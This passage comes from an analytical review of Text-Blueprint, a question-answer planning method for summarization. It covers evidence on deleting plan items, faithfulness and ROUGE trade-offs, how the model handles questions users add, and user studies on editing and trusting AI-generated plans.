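| Wikipedia openings, end-to-end | 60.6 | 64.4 | 39.8 | 37.4 |
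| Wikipedia openings, iterative | 64.4 | 66.6 | 39.5 | 38.8 |
| Television, no plan | 8.4 | – | 31.2 | – |
| Television, end-to-end | 8.5 | 10.0 | 28.2 | 25.5 |
| Television, iterative | 20.8 | 24.1 | 29.9 | 28.1 |

(The rows without a plan show the scores of the ordinary LongT5 model.)

The iterative model's lead over the model without a plan is statistically significant on all three datasets. Narayan and colleagues report no significance test for the end-to-end model's 1.1-point lead on web queries.

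The evidence for deletion is weaker than the steady rise in scores across the table suggests. The significance tests compare each score with the best one for that dataset, not with the score before deletion. On web queries, none of the planning models' scores, before or after deletion, differs significantly from the best. The same is true of the iterative model on television transcripts, so its rise from 20.8 to 24.1 could be chance. The tests directly show a gain from deletion only on the Wikipedia data, where the iterative model has the best score after deletion and its original score of 64.4 is significantly lower.

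Gains on web queries were likely to be small because the human-written summaries in that dataset take most of their wording from the source pages. Only 31 percent of their four-word sequences are new, compared with 98 percent in the television summaries. A model that learns to copy has few chances to invent anything. Even without a plan, more than four fifths of its sentences pass the test. Its plans presumably also contain few unanswerable pairs for the program to delete. Text-Blueprint's models learned from this dataset, so the larger gains on other material are weak evidence about the demonstration.

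The television scores may be too low. Characters often reveal the plot indirectly, in lines scattered over a long transcript, so the classifier may reject many sentences that a viewer would accept. The gap between 8.4 and 20.8 is probably more trustworthy than either score.

Some of the benefit of deletion may come from making plans simpler rather than from removing false material, since simpler sentences are easier to support. Narayan and colleagues also made the iterative model write each sentence from a single question-answer pair, without checking any pair against the source. This version scored as high as the one with deletions, with 85.7 on web queries and 24.8 on television.

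### What the gains cost

Planning lowered ROUGE on web queries from 61.4 to 59.0 for the end-to-end model and to 56.5 for the iterative one. Narayan and colleagues describe both drops as significant, although their table marks the end-to-end score as level with the best. Deleting parts of the plan lowered ROUGE by only another 0.2 points. The drop was larger on television, where the end-to-end model lost 2.7 points, because a shorter plan covers less of what the human writer chose to include.

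Annotators did not prefer the more faithful summaries either. In their rankings for web queries, the unplanned model led the iterative one by 49 percent to 30, a significant difference, and deletion raised the iterative model's share only to 31 percent. The annotators judged fluency and how well each summary matched the content of a human-written one. They were not asked to check claims against the web pages, so invented claims might not have lowered a summary's ranking if they were written fluently.

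The annotators also checked how closely the iterative model followed a plan after deletion, which is the closest the study comes to measuring whether the text obeys an edit. On web queries, the summaries omitted 4.9 percent of the remaining pairs, compared with 5.0 percent for the original plans. On television, omissions rose from 12.0 to 14.2 percent, and the grade for information from outside the plan rose from 1.53 to 1.89 on the three-point scale. The model followed a trimmed plan nearly as well as its own, but on hard material it replaced some of the deleted content with other content. The trimmed plans still contained only the model's own questions. A question typed by a user changes the plan more, and a model might follow it less closely.

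### Whether a deleted topic disappears

Users who delete a question from a plan usually want the text to stop covering its subject. *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured whether this happens in summaries of scientific papers for general readers. Its method was inspired by blueprints, and one co-author, Mirella Lapata, had also worked on Text-Blueprint. Like the interactive model's plans, its plans contain questions without answers, but each question is meant to prompt an explanation, such as an analogy or background.

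Liu and colleagues built the training plans from human-written summaries. A program that analyzes how parts of a text relate to one another found the explanatory passages, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a question for each. They then fine-tuned Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, in two ways. One version writes the plan and then the summary in a single output, as Text-Blueprint does. The other receives a plan written by a separate model as part of its input and writes only the summary.

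The researchers deleted the questions for one type of explanation at a time and measured what share of the summary's text units, roughly clauses, still belonged to that type. These results are for the version that writes the plan first, on SciNews, a dataset of scientific papers and news reports about them.

| Type of explanation deleted | Share of text units before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 4.04% | 0.98% |
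| Comparison | 2.21% | 0.21% |
| Elaboration | 6.47% | 1.25% |
| Explanation | 7.09% | 1.69% |

Deleting questions from the plan removed between three quarters and nine tenths of the targeted material and lowered ROUGE by at most 1.6 points. Results on two biomedical datasets were similar. This is the best evidence that editing a question plan changes what a model writes about. The control is strong but incomplete, since almost a quarter of the "Explanation" material remained after its questions were deleted. The same program labeled the explanations for training and counted them afterwards, so its mistakes affect both the training labels and the counts. The experiment did not test whether a model accurately answers a question that someone adds.

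Liu and colleagues also rebuilt the multi-task blueprint model, which is not part of Text-Blueprint, on Mistral for comparison. On SciNews, Mistral fine-tuned without plans scored 64.1 on an automatic measure of consistency with the source, the blueprint model scored 72.4, and the two new versions scored 72.3 and 72.4. On the biomedical datasets, the blueprint model led the unplanned one by about two points. Question-answer plans therefore helped on a newer model too, but the new kind of plan added almost nothing on this measure. On a check of claims against outside sources, the new versions scored 0.67 and 0.71, compared with 0.62 for the blueprint model.

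The human-written SciNews summaries scored only 45.1 for consistency with the source, lower than every model's. Their writers had added helpful background that the papers lacked, which the measure counted as unsupported. When the researchers checked the summaries against Wikipedia as well as the source, the human-written ones scored highest, at 81.9. Three raters who read summaries of 15 papers also ranked the human-written ones first, followed by the new method, the blueprint model and the unplanned model.

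### Questions added by hand

Two edits in the demonstration paper's appendix show how a model can address a new question without properly answering it. The original plan for "Who plays Queen Lannister in Game of Thrones?" had eight questions. The user kept two about the character Cersei Lannister and the actress who plays her, and added "Has the actress received any awards?" and "Is the actress famous?"

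The model responded that Lena Headey had received "widespread critical acclaim" and was among the most popular and longest-running actors on television. It neither named an award nor said that there were none. Praise is so closely related to awards that a reader in a hurry might take the response as a yes.

The other edit concerns a summary of the Bald and Golden Eagle Protection Act, an American law. The user cut an eight-question plan down to "What is the Bald and Golden Eagle Protection Act?" and added "Can Native Americans ask for an eagle permit?" The model dropped its sentences about fines and prison and ended the new summary with "Native Americans may ask for an eagle permit."

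That sentence may well be true, but it only rewords the question as a statement. It leaves out who qualifies, what the permit allows and where the information came from. A model could write it without finding anything relevant in the documents, because a yes-or-no question already contains a complete claim. An uninformative answer would be easier to notice if the question were "Who can get an eagle permit, and for what purpose?", but Huot and colleagues did not try this kind of change.

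In both examples, the new summary also kept content whose questions the user had deleted. The user had deleted the questions about which book series Cersei appears in and who wrote it, but the summary still named *A Song of Ice and Fire* and George R.R. Martin. The eagle summary kept the law's section number and its ban on taking nests, though the questions about them had been deleted. The interactive model apparently kept its whole opening sentence because a single remaining question was enough to require it.

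Another edit worked better. When asked what degree a software engineer should get, the model recommended a bachelor's degree in computer science or software engineering and added that a master's might be more beneficial. This answers the question, although the example doesn't show which page supports it.

In the method paper, Narayan and colleagues edited an end-to-end plan about the Old English Bulldog by supplying a question about what the dog was bred for and the answer "Fighting in public arenas". The model repeated the answer almost word for word, writing that the dog "was bred for fighting in public arenas." It would probably have repeated a wrong answer in the same way.

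An edit can therefore change the subject of a summary without producing a supported answer. In the appendix examples, including the Statue of Liberty edit, the interactive model usually takes up the subject of a new question. Huot and colleagues chose only a handful of cases, so the examples cannot establish how often this happens overall. The researchers also did not check the answers against the source pages.

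### What studies of users found

Huot and colleagues cite two papers from 2022 to argue that controlling generation gives users a better experience and increases their trust on unfamiliar topics. The experiments in those papers were quite different from Text-Blueprint.

For *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization*, Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022) interviewed 16 people who had tried five mock-up tools, none of which had a plan to edit. In one, participants set the length and style and highlighted passages to include. In others, they chose among finished summaries, edited one, or wrote their own with suggestions. The researchers wrote the "AI" output in advance or typed it during the session, rather than using a working model.

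Most participants wanted at least to proofread a summary and have the final say, but they differed in how much more control they wanted. Cheng and colleagues say they were not trying to find the best kind of interaction. Their interviews are useful evidence of what people want from such tools, but not of whether steering a real model makes its summaries more accurate.

The other paper, *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2022), tested the correction of finished text. Seventy-two people each summarized ten news articles or Reddit posts. Some wrote from scratch, while others edited a summary by a model or a person. Editing improved the supplied summaries, but the edited versions were significantly worse than those written from scratch on Reddit posts, and not significantly different on news. Lai and colleagues found editing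 useful when participants lacked background knowledge, but not when the supplied summary contained inaccurate information. The study therefore offers only limited support for Text-Blueprint, whose users are supposed to catch inaccurate information.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger experiment that directly tested whether people notice bad plans. Its 248 participants used an assistant based on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for six everyday tasks such as exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and setting an alarm. The assistant wrote a list of steps and then carried them out in a simulation. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct individual actions, do both or do neither. Three of the six original plans were flawed.

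The researchers counted trust as well placed when a participant trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a faulty one. This happened in 50 or 51 percent of cases in every group, so the chance to edit made no difference. Trust was well placed 75 to 97 percent of the time on tasks with good plans, but 3 to 27 percent of the time on tasks with flawed ones. Participants trusted most plans regardless of quality, and the correlation between a plan's quality and trust in it was 0.06. The researchers suggest that the flawed plans were convincing because they were clearly organized and covered most of the request.

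Editing improved one flawed plan but made some good ones worse. The currency plan put two transactions into one step. Editing raised its average quality from 2.0 to about 2.35 on a five-point scale, and the share of correct outcomes from zero to between 10 and 13 percent. The alarm plan was already correct, and editing lowered its quality from 5.0 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other. Outcomes were correct 95 and 89 percent of the time in the groups that could not edit the alarm plan, and 75 and 82 percent of the time in the groups that could. Across all six tasks, editing reduced plan quality by a small but statistically significant amount and made participants less confident in the plan.

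These plans were instructions for actions, and a missing step could mean a missed payment. Participants also had the full request, so they could in principle find each flaw by comparing the plan with it. Someone reading a blueprint has to compare it with several web pages, which is more work. But a question with a short answer is easier to check than a multi-step procedure, and a person can notice an absurd pair, like the one about the Sun in the sky example, without looking anything up. The experiment suggests that people are likely to trust a tidy blueprint too much, but its percentages don't apply to summaries.

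He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, studied a task somewhat closer to research. Thirteen people at an industry laboratory, who all often used language models, repaired faulty plans for questions that required searching, calculation and code. Each person used two versions of an editor. Both let users change the plan by hand or ask for the whole plan to be rewritten, and one also let them rewrite a selected part or have the model merge and split steps. Participants made slightly better plans with the simpler version. Their trust in the model's help with merging and splitting grew as they gained experience. Sessions lasted from 70 minutes to almost three hours, and later in them, tired participants stopped checking intermediate results and accepted answers that looked plausible.

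The same researchers tested whether a model should revise a whole plan or only the part a user selects. The choice also matters for Text-Blueprint, where any edit rewrites the entire summary. Rewriting only the selected part left every other step intact, but on arithmetic problems the resulting plans gave the right answer 55 percent of the time, against 84 percent when the model rewrote everything. Nearly all of the shortfall came from repairs that added a step or merged parallel ones. When a repair only reworded a step, rewriting the selected part did slightly better. Keeping the other sentences of a summary fixed might cause similar errors, though sentences depend on one another less strictly than steps in a calculation.

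People seem to enjoy having a plan to work on. In *RECOMPOSER* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026), eight professionals made images using an editable plan of subject, colors and composition, and felt more control and ownership than with ordinary prompts. But an image has no source documents to contradict, and users can feel in control even when the output is inaccurate.

### Editable plans in current assistants

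Some commercial products now let users change a plan before the main work begins. He, Kim and colleagues describe how users of Gemini Deep Research, Google's research assistant, review a generated plan and ask for changes in the chat. They put the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in the same group. They also describe two newer systems, Cocoa and Magentic-UI, in which users can add, rewrite or remove steps directly. They do not trace any of these products to Text-Blueprint.

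A research plan sets out what the assistant should investigate, so editing it can lead to new searches and different sources. A blueprint only lists what the summary will cover, and editing it apparently starts no new search.
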